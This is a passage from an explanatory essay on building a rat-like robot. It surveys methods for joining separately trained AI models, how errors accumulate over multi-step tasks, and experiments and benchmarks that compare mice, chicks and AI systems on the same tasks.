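The difficulty therefore depends on how much of the world an instinct involves. Walking needs a body, gravity and rough ground, all of which simulators handle well. Burrowing needs soil that packs and collapses realistically. Training a mother to care for her young first requires building simulated pups that get cold, call out and die if she neglects them.

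## Systems assembled from separately trained models

Even if an engineer solved those problems for each instinct and trained a good network for each, the networks would still have to share one body. Roboticists already face a milder version of this problem, because they often have one model that interprets instructions and another that moves an arm. They have tried four main ways of joining such models: having one model select from another's skills, using a slow model to guide a fast one, training new connections between finished networks, and blending several networks' weights into one. The experiments mostly involve language models or robots doing household jobs, so they test instincts only indirectly.

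### A planner that picks from a list of skills

The best-known early example is SayCan, from Google's robotics group. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a wheeled robot with one arm a list of short skills such as "find a sponge". A large language model took a person's request and the steps so far, and gave each skill a probability of being a sensible next step. Another network took the camera image and estimated each skill's chance of succeeding from there. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest score:

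score = P(skill is a useful next step) × P(skill succeeds from here)

Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and there is no sponge in view. With made-up probabilities, three of the scores might be:

- "pick up the sponge": 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- "find a sponge": 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- "go to the table": 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

With the language model alone, the robot would try to grab a sponge that isn't there. With the combined score, it looks for one first. Once a sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises, and that skill scores highest in the next round. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

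The researchers tried 101 requests in a copy of an office kitchen. The system chose a correct plan for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, those figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the copy fell to 67%. The estimates helped most when the right answer depended on the robot's current situation, raising the share of correct plans for those requests from 18% to 64%.

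To test the robot without its planner, the researchers gave each whole request directly to the network that performed the skills, and it completed none. When they replaced each request with the closest command the network knew, it completed 9%, all single-step requests. This is a weak baseline, because the network had trained on short commands. The robot clearly needed a planner, but a single network trained on long requests might have done much better.

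SayCan's parts are easy to replace because they are connected through a list of named skills. With a weaker language model in place of the original, the robot completed 61% of requests instead of 74%. The researchers also added skills for opening and closing drawers. The planner planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because its movements failed at some step. The planner also recorded each skill as finished whether or not it had worked.

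### A slow model guiding a fast one

A robot losing its grip on a cup can't wait for a planner to choose the next skill. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, which has two parts that run at different speeds. The slow part is a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, which processes camera images and a written instruction ten times a second. It passes its internal activity, not words, to the fast part, which also receives the positions of the robot's joints and produces 120 movement commands a second.

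On a real humanoid, the model had to pass an object from one hand to the other and put it on a shelf. It scored 11.5 out of 15, counting half a point when it grasped the object but failed to place it. It also put unfamiliar objects into an unfamiliar container in 11 of 15 attempts. Nvidia's researchers had trained the two parts together, so the fast part could learn to use what the slow part produced. The experiment supports dividing the work between a slow part and a fast part, but it doesn't show that an engineer can connect two models that were trained separately.

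Nvidia's GR00T 2, from November 2026, provides a much fairer baseline than SayCan's because it could already assemble toys on its own. According to the Russian-language article *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), Nvidia paired it with a reasoning model that splits a long job into stages, checks progress and chooses the next step. Starting from scattered parts, the pair assembled a toy plane, tractor and car in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts. Without the reasoning model, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84, depending on the toy. These results come from Nvidia's own tests.

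The reasoning model is also slow. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that a robot sorting rubbish waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. A mouse can start reacting to a looming shadow within 250 milliseconds. A robot that had to escape from hawks would therefore need a direct route from its detector to its legs, like the one mice have. A smaller version of GR00T 2, running on a computer inside the robot, takes 124 milliseconds per prediction and might be fast enough if someone trained it to flee.

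### New connections between finished networks

*LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) joined two language models without changing either model's weights. Its method, CALM, adds small trained connections at several depths. Each connection converts the smaller model's internal activity to the size the larger model uses. An attention layer then selects what is relevant to the larger model's current activity and adds it to that activity. Both models receive the same text, and the larger one produces the answer.

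In one experiment, the smaller model had memorised 25,000 invented codes, each standing for a number, but was bad at arithmetic. The larger model was fairly good at arithmetic but had never seen the codes. The test was to solve sums written in code. For example, if three codes stand for 10, 22 and 24, the first plus the second minus the third is 8. The smaller model got 0.7% of these right and the larger one got none. When joined, they got 84.3% right, although the examples used to train the connections covered only a fifth of the codes.

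The result was less clear when the joined pair was compared with a version of the larger model trained further on the smaller model's subject. On school maths problems in 25 languages with little written text, the joined pair scored 21.4% and the retrained model 19.8%. On a test of writing short programs, the pair scored 32.2% and the retrained model 43.0%. But retraining also made the larger model worse at explaining code, while joining the models did not.

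This suggests that an engineer could build an instinct such as fleeing home by freezing a hawk detector and a navigation network, then training a small connection between them so that detecting a hawk triggers a run to the burrow. The training would require examples of the combined skill, so the engineer would first have to get some robot to flee home. Bansal and colleagues also did not test their method on robots, where a small error in one movement changes the situation for the next.

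### Blending the weights

An engineer can also combine several networks into one of the same size. The engineer trains copies of a network on different tasks, then averages or adds the resulting changes to their weights. This often works for language and image models. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried it on robot policies that had each learned different tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The merged policies never succeeded.

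Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a network that behaves differently. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. One copy has weights of 1 and 4, and another has weights of 4 and 1, so both multiply the input by 4. Averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply the input by 6.25.

Fu and colleagues found two causes in real policies. When they merged four tasks, more than 75% of the changed weights were useful to only one of them. The layers that produce movements had also diverged, especially the last ones. The researchers redesigned the network to switch off changes irrelevant to the current task and kept a separate final section for each task. A router used the first camera image to choose the right settings. This version succeeded in 90.2% of attempts on LIBERO and 90% on a real arm, about as well as the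 separate policies.

*Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, identified another cause. Each policy converts between physical movements and the numbers inside its network, and each had adjusted this conversion to suit its own task, so the same internal numbers could mean different movements in different policies. When the researchers retrained the policies with the conversion fixed, the average success rate of four merging methods across 18 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 17.0% to 52.8%. In one scene, a robot running a merged policy with mismatched conversions drifted 54 cm from where it should have stayed, while one with a shared conversion moved less than 0.1 cm.

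Byrnes's Thought Assessors solve a similar problem in the same way, by sending their predictions along lines whose meaning stays fixed.

Zhang and colleagues then built a system, PolicyWeave, that merges only the policies relevant to the current task. After each policy had trained on its own task by reinforcement learning, PolicyWeave succeeded in 74.1% of attempts, close to the separate policies' 76.2%. A single network trained on all 18 tasks, with about the same total number of reinforcement learning steps, reached 60.7%. On a real robot arm with four tasks, PolicyWeave reached 67.5%, while two models trained on all four tasks reached 48.8% and 42.5%. Each model made only 20 attempts per task, but the differences are fairly large.

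This is the best evidence here that separate training can beat joint training. However, PolicyWeave rarely merges policies. On ten long LIBERO tasks, it used an average of 1.076 at a time. Its success rate was 66.2% when the researchers made it always combine two, and 73.2% when it always used one. The policies were also small modifications of the same parent network, one of Nvidia's GR00T models. Only their last stage of training was separate, so the result provides little evidence about joining networks that have nothing in common.

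Merging less closely related models still degrades their performance. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore general language and vision skills to robot policies by merging them with a vision-language model. Blending the models in fixed proportions reduced success to zero on all three kitchen tasks tested. A more careful method kept most of the robots' skill, but one policy's success rate at opening a fridge fell from 78% to 56%.

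### Conflicts and unfamiliar situations

Averaging can also fail when every module's output is correct. Suppose a rat-like robot is running towards a rock, and its escape module steers left while its navigation module steers right. Either would avoid the rock, but the average of the two goes straight into it. Letting one module control the body at a time is usually safer, so the robot needs a way to choose which one.

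PolicyWeave chooses at the start of a task, using the first camera image and the instruction, and keeps that choice until the task ends. This works for stacking blocks, but a robot rat that chose its foraging policy on leaving the burrow would keep foraging even if a hawk attacked. It would have to choose again several times a second, and then it might dither, like the robot that turned back and forth between food and water.

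The system can also choose the wrong policy. On the ten long LIBERO tasks, PolicyWeave ranked the correct policy highest in 93.6% of cases, but at least one policy had trained on each task, as the method assumes. If the burrow floods and no module has learned about floods, one module will still have the highest score. An engineer could add a minimum score below which the robot stops moving, but stopping would be a bad response to a flood. Real rats cope better, and some swim and dive at the first opportunity.

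A situation can be new to the whole system even if it is familiar to each part. A navigation module might work at walking pace but lose track of its position when the escape module makes the robot sprint. Testing the modules one at a time would not reveal this failure.

### How errors accumulate

Most useful behaviour takes several steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, ten steps in a row all succeed with probability:

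0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a robot would complete a hundred steps about 0.6% of the time. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, it would need each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Real failures are not independent, and this can make long tasks even harder. If a robot arm picks up a cup slightly off-centre, that step has succeeded, but the next one begins from a position the robot may never have practised. This probably hurt the merged policies on LIBERO's long tasks. With the shared conversion, the four merging methods met on average 54% to 61% of each task's goals at some point, but completed only 14% to 28% of the tasks.

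Retrying makes a big difference. If the robot notices every failure and can repeat each step once, the chance that a step fails twice is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Ten steps then succeed with probability:

0.9975¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

This may be partly why the reasoning model, which monitored progress, helped GR00T 2 so much. But the robot must detect its errors, and Infobae reports that GR00T 2 sometimes misses subtle ones, such as a screw left half-turned.

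Foraging and nest-building could work with fairly unreliable modules and good checking, because a rat that drops a seed can pick it up again. Escape needs to work the first time, since a rat that runs the wrong way from a hawk may die. Fortunately, escape is short, and a mouse only has to detect the threat, turn towards shelter and run.

### Being able to eat and deciding to eat

All of these robots need a person to tell them what to do. A grasping model may pick up food 95% of the time, but nothing in it determines when the robot should eat. SayCan's score combines the chance that a skill will work with how well the skill serves a person's request, so it can't be computed without a request.

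An engineer could replace the request with a need:

score = strength of need × P(skill succeeds from here)

Let hunger be 0.8 and the chance of getting a pellet 0.9, so eating scores 0.72. If danger is 0.6 and escape would succeed with probability 0.95, fleeing scores 0.57, and the robot eats. If danger rises to 0.8, fleeing scores 0.76, and the robot runs. (All of these numbers are made up.)

The formula fails when the robot is cornered. If danger is 1.0 but the chance of escape is 0.1, fleeing scores only 0.1, so the robot keeps eating beside the predator. A rat in that position needs other options, such as freezing or fighting, and danger also has to make food less attractive. The programmer would have to find each of these cases and decide how to weigh hunger against danger, and better grasping would not help with any of this.

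A language model used as the planner could supply some of the missing motivation. If a program inserted "your battery is at 12%" into the model's instructions, the model would probably send the robot to its charger. This is an easy way to use what people have written about hunger and danger. It works best for needs that a sensor can measure and a sentence can describe, and it would be too slow for evading a hawk.

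An instinct also has to train the learner, as when the hawk attack taught the imaginary rat to fear the drainpipe. SayCan and CALM combine already trained models without changing those models' weights, even after a bad experience.

### A rat made of parts

A simple rat-like machine might have four modules, for threat, foraging, navigation and nesting. The table gives the closest trained or learning system for each. It lists a link as missing if none of the robots and networks discussed so far has it.

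| Module | Takes in, and produces | Closest counterpart today | Missing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Images and sounds; an alarm and a movement | Partial: image networks can learn to detect hawks, and trained controllers can make robots run | An alarm that interrupts every other module, and one that teaches the robot which places to avoid |
| Foraging | Images, smells and hunger; approaching, taking or refusing food | Partial: robot policies pick up and carry objects that a person names | Hunger that changes a trained policy's goals; sickness hours later that changes what the robot eats |
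| Navigation | Images and the robot's own motion; a position and a route | Good for places: RatSLAM learns a map with a structure its designers supplied | A constantly updated direction to shelter, sent to the threat module |
| Nesting | Soil, loose material, temperature and young; digging, carrying and building | None for burrows: GR00T 2's toy assembly is the closest | Cold or pregnancy that starts the work, and a signal that the nest is finished |

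The navigation row is the strongest, though performance still depends on the robot. In the simulated kitchen, PolicyWeave reached its assigned destination in 62% of attempts, which is far less reliable than RatSLAM was at office deliveries. The nesting row is the weakest, partly because nobody has a good simulation of soil or enough recordings of rats digging.

If a hawk attacked while this machine was carrying food, the threat module would have to take control of the legs within a fraction of a second. It would need the direction of the burrow, which only the navigation module could supply. The foraging module would have to drop the food, or keep it if it was light enough to run with. Afterwards, the machine would have to record the place as dangerous and eventually go back to foraging. It could fail at any of these points even if every module were excellent.

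Some of the missing links look easy to build. The direction to shelter could be a single angle measured from the front of the robot's head, like the signal a mouse's cortex supplies. The angle would keep its meaning as the navigation module learned new places, whereas a connection trained on the module's internal activity, as in CALM, might stop working.

The link from sickness to food is much harder to build. The machine needs a record of what it ate over several hours, something that counts as sickness, and a way to change the foraging policy after one bad meal without damaging everything else that policy has learned. No fixed signal like an angle would do all of this. It may be best to leave this instinct out of a robot that runs on electricity, but a similar one would help the robot connect a failing motor with the wet ground it crossed that morning.

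### Training one network for everything

An engineer could avoid these links by training a single network on all the tasks. The network would turn all the robot's sensor readings into movements, and training would determine how its parts exchange information. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of self-driving cars and robots, describes robotics as converging on this approach, though long-term robustness and safety testing remain unsolved.

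Without its reasoning model, GR00T 2 is a single large policy, which Nvidia trained on more than 400,000 hours of video from people wearing head cameras, plus robot data. On 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, it averaged 40% success with no demonstrations, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. But Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations, so the 95% figure overstates how well it learns new tasks.

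Performance also varies widely between tasks. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compares several trained policies on a low-cost robot arm. The policies moved a pen in 70% to 95% of attempts, but succeeded in only 0% to 10% of attempts at a task that required sorting objects by colour. A hand-written program with a camera can easily sort by colour, so an engineer who connected one to the arm might get better results than any of these networks.

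Training one network on everything together can also hold back individual skills. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the separate policies' average success rate by 10.6 percentage points, but the jointly trained network's by only 2.6. Merel and colleagues had similar trouble with the virtual rodent's escape task.

A single network would make some of a robot rat's conflicts easier to resolve. If training included hawks that attacked during meals, the network could learn when to abandon food without anyone writing a rule. But somebody would still have to simulate or record those attacks, which is no easier for one network than for a separate threat module.

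A rare but vital reaction would also be harder to protect in a single network. An engineer can test a separate threat module against thousands of simulated attacks and then freeze it, so that later training in foraging can't alter it. If the same weights produce both foraging and escape, further practice at foraging may weaken the escape, so the engineer would have to repeat the attack tests after every round of training. A reasonable compromise would be to train one large network for seeing, moving and handling objects, and keep a small, frozen threat module that can override it. The module would still have to distinguish threats from harmless animals, because a robot that fled from every passing pigeon would have little time to forage.

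## Tests that set animals and machines the same task

The obvious way to compare a robot rat with a real one is to give both the same task and see which does better. Researchers have run such tests on mice, chicks and many kinds of program. Sometimes the animals win easily and sometimes the machines do, partly because "the same task" can mean very different things.

### What makes a comparison fair

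Suppose a rat and a program both have to find water in a dark maze. The rat feels the walls with its whiskers and keeps track of its own steps. If the program gets a map of the maze, its problem is much easier, so a fair test has to give the program roughly the same information the rat has.

The body also affects the comparison, since a program that moves by issuing the command "forward" can't stumble or get tired. This is fine if the test only measures navigation, but then a win doesn't show that the program could get a real robot through the maze.

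Experience is the hardest thing to match between animals and machines because it is unclear when to start counting it. An adult rat that has never been in a maze still has months of other practice, as well as the direction-tracking cells it had as a pup. A network with random weights has neither, while a language model has trained on a large part of what people have written about mazes. The winner can also depend on whether testers count rewards, hours, steps or images.

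The measure of success can also be unfair, because the animal may have a different goal. A program rewarded for finding water will collect it for as long as it runs, while a mouse stops when it is no longer thirsty. Before then, the mouse may also explore passages that have no water, which counts against it if the score is the number of rewards.

How closely the conditions for the animal and the machine need to match depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a network learns as efficiently as a rat, researchers have to match their experience carefully. But someone who just wants a machine that can do what a rat does may not care if it needed a thousand times as much practice, as long as the practice was easy to provide.

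### Chicks and networks raised with one object

Experimenters can control everything a newborn chick sees from the moment it first sees anything. Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object the chick saw was a virtual one that rotated through 60 degrees. Each chick became attached to this object, as newly hatched chicks normally do to their mother.

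In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. He counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks did well with all 11 new angles, even though turning one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other does.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave neural networks similar visual experience. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent around it, and recorded 80,000 images from the agent's viewpoint for each of four rearing conditions. They then trained vision transformers on these images. This type of network has few built-in assumptions about images and is usually trained on millions of them. The networks learned, without labels, to produce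 similar internal representations for images recorded within 300 milliseconds of each other, which works because successive views usually show the same thing.

All the transformers except the smallest recognised the objects from new angles about as well as the chicks did, or better. Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need more data than newborn chicks. Convolutional networks, which have a built-in prior for images, scored 7.3% higher than the main transformer. So a good prior seems to help with this task, but a network can learn the task without it.

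Whether the chicks and networks really had similar amounts of data depends on how we count it. The 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of looking. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal that is awake half the time takes in about 430,000 images in its first day. At that rate, a week would provide:

430,000 × 7 = about 3 million images

But each network went through its 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The networks therefore had far fewer different images than a chick, but more than twice as many chances to learn from an image.

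The final test was less well matched. To score a network, the researchers trained a small classifier on its output, using labelled images of both objects. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test week. When scored without labels, the network still did better than chance, but this is a much lower standard than matching the chicks.

The networks also learned passively from recorded images, whereas the chicks chose where to go and what to look at. A chick approaches its object because of an instinctive attachment, which the networks lacked, so the experiment used the labelled classifier in its place. The result is good evidence that a general learner can acquire this kind of vision from limited experience, but it doesn't show how to build the attachment.

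### Mice in a dark labyrinth

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, let untrained mice explore a branching maze in the dark. Each mouse made about 2,000 decisions an hour about which way to go. After only about ten rewards, the mice could make correct 10-bit choices, which is like picking the right option out of:

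2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities

Many mice improved abruptly from one minute to the next, as if they had suddenly understood something about the maze.

The researchers say the mice learned about 1,000 times faster than mice do in standard experiments, where they repeatedly choose between two options. This figure doesn't directly compare mice with machines, but it does suggest that many laboratory tasks greatly underestimate how fast mice can learn. Caltech's *mice can learn much faster than previously thought* adds that graduate students given a simulated version of the maze did about as well as the mice.

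*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared mice and people with machines. In an hour, the mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards, and people playing a video game version collected 16.4. The researchers then tested a deep Q-network, which is a standard reinforcement learning program, and OpenAI's language model o1-mini. Each could sense only whether each of its four sides had a wall, a reward or an empty space.

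With only this information, neither program collected any rewards. The researchers then gave the programs their position and orientation, which animals estimate from their own movements. The Q-network learned the best route, but only after 100,000 steps. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than the average for mice and people over a similar period, before its record of the maze became too long for it to process.

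A mouse making 2,000 decisions an hour would take 50 hours to make 100,000, the number of steps the Q-network took. A step in the simulated maze is smaller than a choice between passages, so the real difference in experience is smaller than that comparison implies. The Q-network needed only a minute of computing for its steps, while o1-mini took about seven hours and cost $15. For a builder with a good simulator, the Q-network might be the better choice even though it learns slowly.

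Guimarães and colleagues point out that other algorithms, such as Dyna, can easily solve this maze by exploiting its grid structure. Dyna learns a model of how its actions change the world, then trains on that model. Assuming a grid is a strong prior, and it may not help much in a real burrow. The experiment shows that one common kind of learner is slow and that a language model from 2024 was poor at this task, but not that machines in general need thousands of rewards.

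The experiment also shows how instincts can improve learning. The researchers had to pay people to return to the start of the maze, whereas mice went back by themselves for food and safety. Mice also kept exploring after they had learned the way to the water, which most people did not. They probably missed some rewards as a result, but unlike the people, they became better at taking long, direct routes to the water from elsewhere in the maze.

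### Why mice learn so fast

*Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) reviews research on rapid learning and emphasizes internal models, which let an animal predict what its actions will do. When a prediction is wrong, the animal can correct the model instead of learning the whole task again. In one experiment, mice moved a joystick for 75 trials, then for 100 trials in which a disturbance pushed it off course, and then for another 75 without the disturbance. The last 75 trials show whether a mouse has updated its model, because a mouse that has will briefly keep correcting for the missing disturbance.

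Animals can also reuse the structure of an earlier problem. In another experiment that Mathis describes, mice had to visit four rewarded places on a small grid in a repeating order. Each task used different places but kept the four-place loop. After practising several tasks, mice could use this structure on the first trial of a new one. Mathis also mentions the genomic bottleneck and, like Karpathy, compares what evolution supplies to pretraining.

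Some of the learning seems to happen before there is any reward. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice exploring a new arena learned which route to a shelter was shortest before anything had threatened them. An inherited preference for short, direct routes could then guide their choice when they need to escape.

This helps explain why the Q-network was so slow. Suppose it takes 1,000 turns to find water for the first time. By then, a program that only learns which actions lead to reward has learned almost nothing useful. A mouse that has been recording which passage leads where already has most of a map, so a single reward may be enough for it to plan a route. The mouse can only build this map if it explores without reward, and the urge to do that is an instinct.

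Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues reported similar results in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (September 2026), using a maze they could rearrange. Ordinary mice learned a complex route within a few rewards and could then solve similar problems. Computer models of their behaviour suggested that the mice had learned much of what they needed before the first reward.

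More surprisingly, mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could do all of this too, and they remembered the task for weeks. They took longer mainly because they explored less efficiently. This counts against the view that the cortex is the part of a rodent that learns quickly, and it suggests that a system can quickly learn to navigate without resembling a cortex. It doesn't refute Byrnes, whose Learning Subsystem also includes the striatum and cerebellum. The mutants had developed without these structures, so other parts of their brains may have taken over some of the work as they grew up. The study is a new preprint, so other laboratories have had little time to check it.

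A mouse could also owe its speed to its innate sense of position and direction. *PacMouse* describes an experiment that removes this advantage. The mouse makes every decision at one physical junction, where motorised gates control access to four arms. Each choice moves it to another place in a hidden network that exists only in the computer, so it can't use landmarks or its own steps to work out where it is. Mice still frequently beat a range of simple programs on the same problem. The significance of this result depends on how good those programs were, but the mice evidently rely on more than their sense of position and direction.

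### Mouse vs. AI

A 2025 competition may be the fairest contest between mice and machines so far. Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025), in *Mouse vs. AI*, trained mice to run on a floating ball, with their heads held still, while screens showed a scene with trees, shrubs and moving shadows. A mouse had five seconds to reach a grey target and earn a drop of water. Competitors trained programs on the same virtual scene, using greyscale images of 86 by 155 pixels. For both mice and programs, the target began close by and moved further away as they improved.

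The organisers tested each program in normal conditions, in fog, which it had been able to practise in, and with three other visual disturbances that it had never met. The score was the average of two numbers:

score = (average success rate + success rate in the worst condition) / 2

The second term penalises a program that does well overall but fails completely in, say, poor light. According to the Mouse vs AI competition website, mice's success dropped only modestly when the view got worse. The organisers' own early programs often failed.

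The competitors soon did much better. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, which had only two convolutional layers. It averaged 96.8% and reached 94% in its worst condition, for a score of 95.4%. A 24-layer network averaged 81% and fell to 51% in its worst condition. Training a smaller network of the same type on artificially altered images, a popular way to make vision more reliable, reduced its score from 87.7% to 59.8%. Rescaling the images to allow for changes in overall brightness raised the winning program's score by 3.6 percentage points.

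Expert mice routinely succeeded in more than 70% of trials, so the winning program was probably at least as good as a typical mouse. However, 70% was the standard for finishing training, not the mice's average.

The mice learned from less practice, needing about 13 sessions, or a little over four hours if each session lasted 20 minutes. The winning program trained for 1.75 million steps, which would take nearly 11 hours even at 45 steps a second, the rate at which the mice's screens refreshed. But the mice began with working eyes and legs, while the program began with random weights, so needing two or three times as much practice is not much of a disadvantage. However, the program's body was easier to control, because it set its speed directly while a mouse had to run on a ball.

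A separate part of the competition tested whether a program's internal activity could predict the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. The best network had almost 13 times as many parameters as the program that won the foraging task but scored only slightly higher, 0.152 compared with 0.145 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neural recordings are noisy, so no program could score 1. Still, a network can evidently do the foraging task very well without closely resembling the mouse's visual cortex.

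### Surviving without caution

A program can match an animal's success rate while behaving very differently. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, put eight thirsty mice in an arena with obstacles, where a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated copy of the arena. The agent moved at a similar relative speed and could detect the robot only when it was in view. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point if the robot caught it.

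The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the agent in about 80%. But the mice visited 77% of the arena, and the agent only 21%. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, while none of the agent's did. The mice waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, whereas the agent set off immediately. The mice started avoiding the robot after one puff of air, but the agent usually needed several.

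Han and colleagues say the agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation. This is true, but the reward they wrote gave it little reason to have one. With made-up numbers, suppose a fast route succeeds 80% of the time, while a slow route succeeds 90% of the time but the delay reduces the value of the water to 0.7. If capture costs 1 point, the expected rewards are:

- fast route: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.60
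- slow route: 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.53

The agent should take the fast route. If the penalty for capture were 200 points, the fast route would be worth −39.2 and the slow route about −19.4, so the agent should take the slow one.

When the researchers multiplied the penalty for captures in the agent's stored experience by 200, the agent began to explore more and follow walls. It still did not wait at the entrance, so they added a mechanism that made it avoid actions whose outcomes it was unsure about. With both changes, the overlap between the places the agent and the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%.

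This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build instincts, because two fairly simple changes to the learning process produced something that looks like caution, without any rule about walls or entrances. However, the researchers had recordings of mice to match, and they found the factor of 200 by trying different values. The right settings would be harder to find for an instinct that nobody had measured.

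When a large language model controlled the simulated mouse, it took risks much as the original agent did, even though people have written a lot about mice hiding from predators.

### Tests from animal psychology

Mazes and predators test a small part of what an animal can do. The Animal-AI Olympics tested more, with tasks based on experiments in animal cognition. GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* lists ten categories, including getting food, avoiding danger, numerosity, causal reasoning and object permanence (knowing that something still exists when it is out of sight). Competitors knew only the names and short descriptions of the categories. They could try their programs on 300 sample problems, but saw only a score for each category.

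Keeping the exact problems secret made the competition a better test of general ability, because nobody could design a program around them. It also made the programs' situation more like an animal's, since a crow or a rat doesn't get to practise a psychologist's test beforehand.

Language models now make this kind of secrecy much harder. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. The models received general advice, such as to pay attention to rewards and remember where they had been, but had to discover each task's goal. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with a reference value of 78.9% for rodents. The best model with openly available weights reached 68%, and choosing actions at random reached 38%.

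The largest improvement was in the radial arm maze, where the subject has to collect food from four of eight arms without revisiting an arm. The best open model succeeded in 10% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all. The reference rate for rodents was 70%.

These results don't show that a language model is better than a rat at rat tasks. Bugaud took the rodent figures from published experiments with different conditions and measures of success, and says they are only approximate. For each task, a model's overall score used whichever of three display formats it did best in. Converting the tasks to text also removed the main difficulty from some of them. In the Morris water maze, a rodent has to remember the location of a platform it can't see, but the text map shows the platform as a symbol. A simple program that finds the symbol and moves to it succeeds every time.

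Unlike rats, the models have probably also trained on descriptions of these famous experiments. Their scores depended heavily on how the tasks were presented. One model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% when Bugaud changed settings such as how many actions it had to choose at once.

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) tested four language models, which received the rules of a maze and a text description of what happened after each action. None did better than a random walk in mazes of 5 by 4 squares or larger. Most were small, cheap models, so the result doesn't show what the strongest ones could do. But it suggests that CheeseBench would be much harder if the models had to remember a maze instead of seeing it from above.

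### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much more demanding standard, the "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. An artificial animal, which can be a robot or a simulation, passes the embodied test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

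Zador and colleagues propose starting with simple animals, such as worms and flies, then moving to fish, rodents and primates. At each stage, researchers would compare the machine with recordings of real animals, using shared tasks and software so that laboratories could measure progress. In 2022, they wrote that no AI system was close to passing such tests, and that no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young.

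Nobody appears to have run a complete test of this kind for a rat or mouse. Han's experiment resembles a small part of one, because it compared the paths that a mouse and a machine took as well as their success. The virtual rodent that imitates real rats is another part, though it needs a recording of a rat to follow.

The proposal also leaves important details open. Two real rats don't behave identically, so the standard has to allow for normal variation. One solution would be to show judges pairs of recordings, some of two rats and some of a rat and a machine, and see whether they can tell which pairs include a machine. The length of the recordings would matter a lot, because a machine might pass for a rat during ten seconds of walking but fail when it had to decide when to go home.

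This tests whether a machine replicates an animal's behaviour, so a machine could fail by performing too well. The program that won the mouse competition might be recognisable as a machine because it succeeds in 97% of trials. If a machine only has to be as capable as a rat, comparing what the two can achieve would make more sense.

### What machines have matched so far

Machines have matched animals on several narrow tasks. In a comparison with chicks rather than rats, networks learned to recognise an object from new angles after training on images of very limited surroundings. A small network can steer towards a target in fog about as reliably as expert mice, or better, and a reinforcement learning agent can avoid a robot predator nearly as often as a mouse does. The best language models can keep track of visited places on a text map, but no one has shown that they could do this from the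 sensory input a rat receives.

The clearest remaining gap between animals and machines is in learning from very little real-world experience. Mice can learn a route after about ten rewards and avoid a threat after one fright, while standard reinforcement learning agents need many more examples. A program with the right map-building prior might close much of the gap in route learning in a simple maze. The result would be more convincing if the program also worked in a noisy, continuous environment that its designers had not seen. Guimarães and colleagues want to try this next.

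There seems to be no shared test for many of a rat's instincts, including burrowing, nest-building, mating, caring for pups, learning about food from another rat's breath, and connecting sickness with a meal eaten hours earlier. Even a machine that passed a separate test for each would not necessarily have rat-level intelligence, because most of these experiments give the subject one goal and last for minutes or hours. A better test would leave a robot for several weeks in a changing enclosure with unreliable energy sources, shelter and something that hunted it, and measure how long it kept itself running without help.

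## Estimates of how hard a rat-level machine would be

No robot has spent weeks in an enclosure like that, so we have only indirect evidence of how hard it would be to build one that survived. Computing power is the easiest requirement to estimate and probably the least important.

### Computing power

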